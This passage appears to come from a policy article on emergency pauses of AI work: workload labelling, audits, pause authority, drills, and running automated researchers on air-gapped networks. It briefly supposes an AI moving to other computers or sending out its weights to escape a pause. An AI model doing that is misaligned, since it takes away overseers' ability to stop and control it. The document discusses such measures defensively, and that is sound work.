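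A workable procedure would require the developer to label its workloads and an auditor to check the labels. The parties would also have to agree in advance who can order a pause, which services must continue, and what evidence allows work to resume. Without this preparation, a company may have to do much of the work during the emergency, as OpenAI's decision to review each workload separately in July shows. Regular practice would show whether the switches work and how long the whole process takes.

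Pausing an AI works better if it can't move to other computers. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend running some tests and uses of automated researchers on *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to the outside. Isolation makes it harder for a model to send out its weights. It also makes the AI less useful for work that needs current information or outside services, so companies will be reluctant to isolate everything.

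All these powers could be misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. That company's owners, or the government itself, could then gain the unchecked power that the system was supposed to prevent. As a precaution, an emergency pause could take effect at once but end after a few days unless a court confirmed it.
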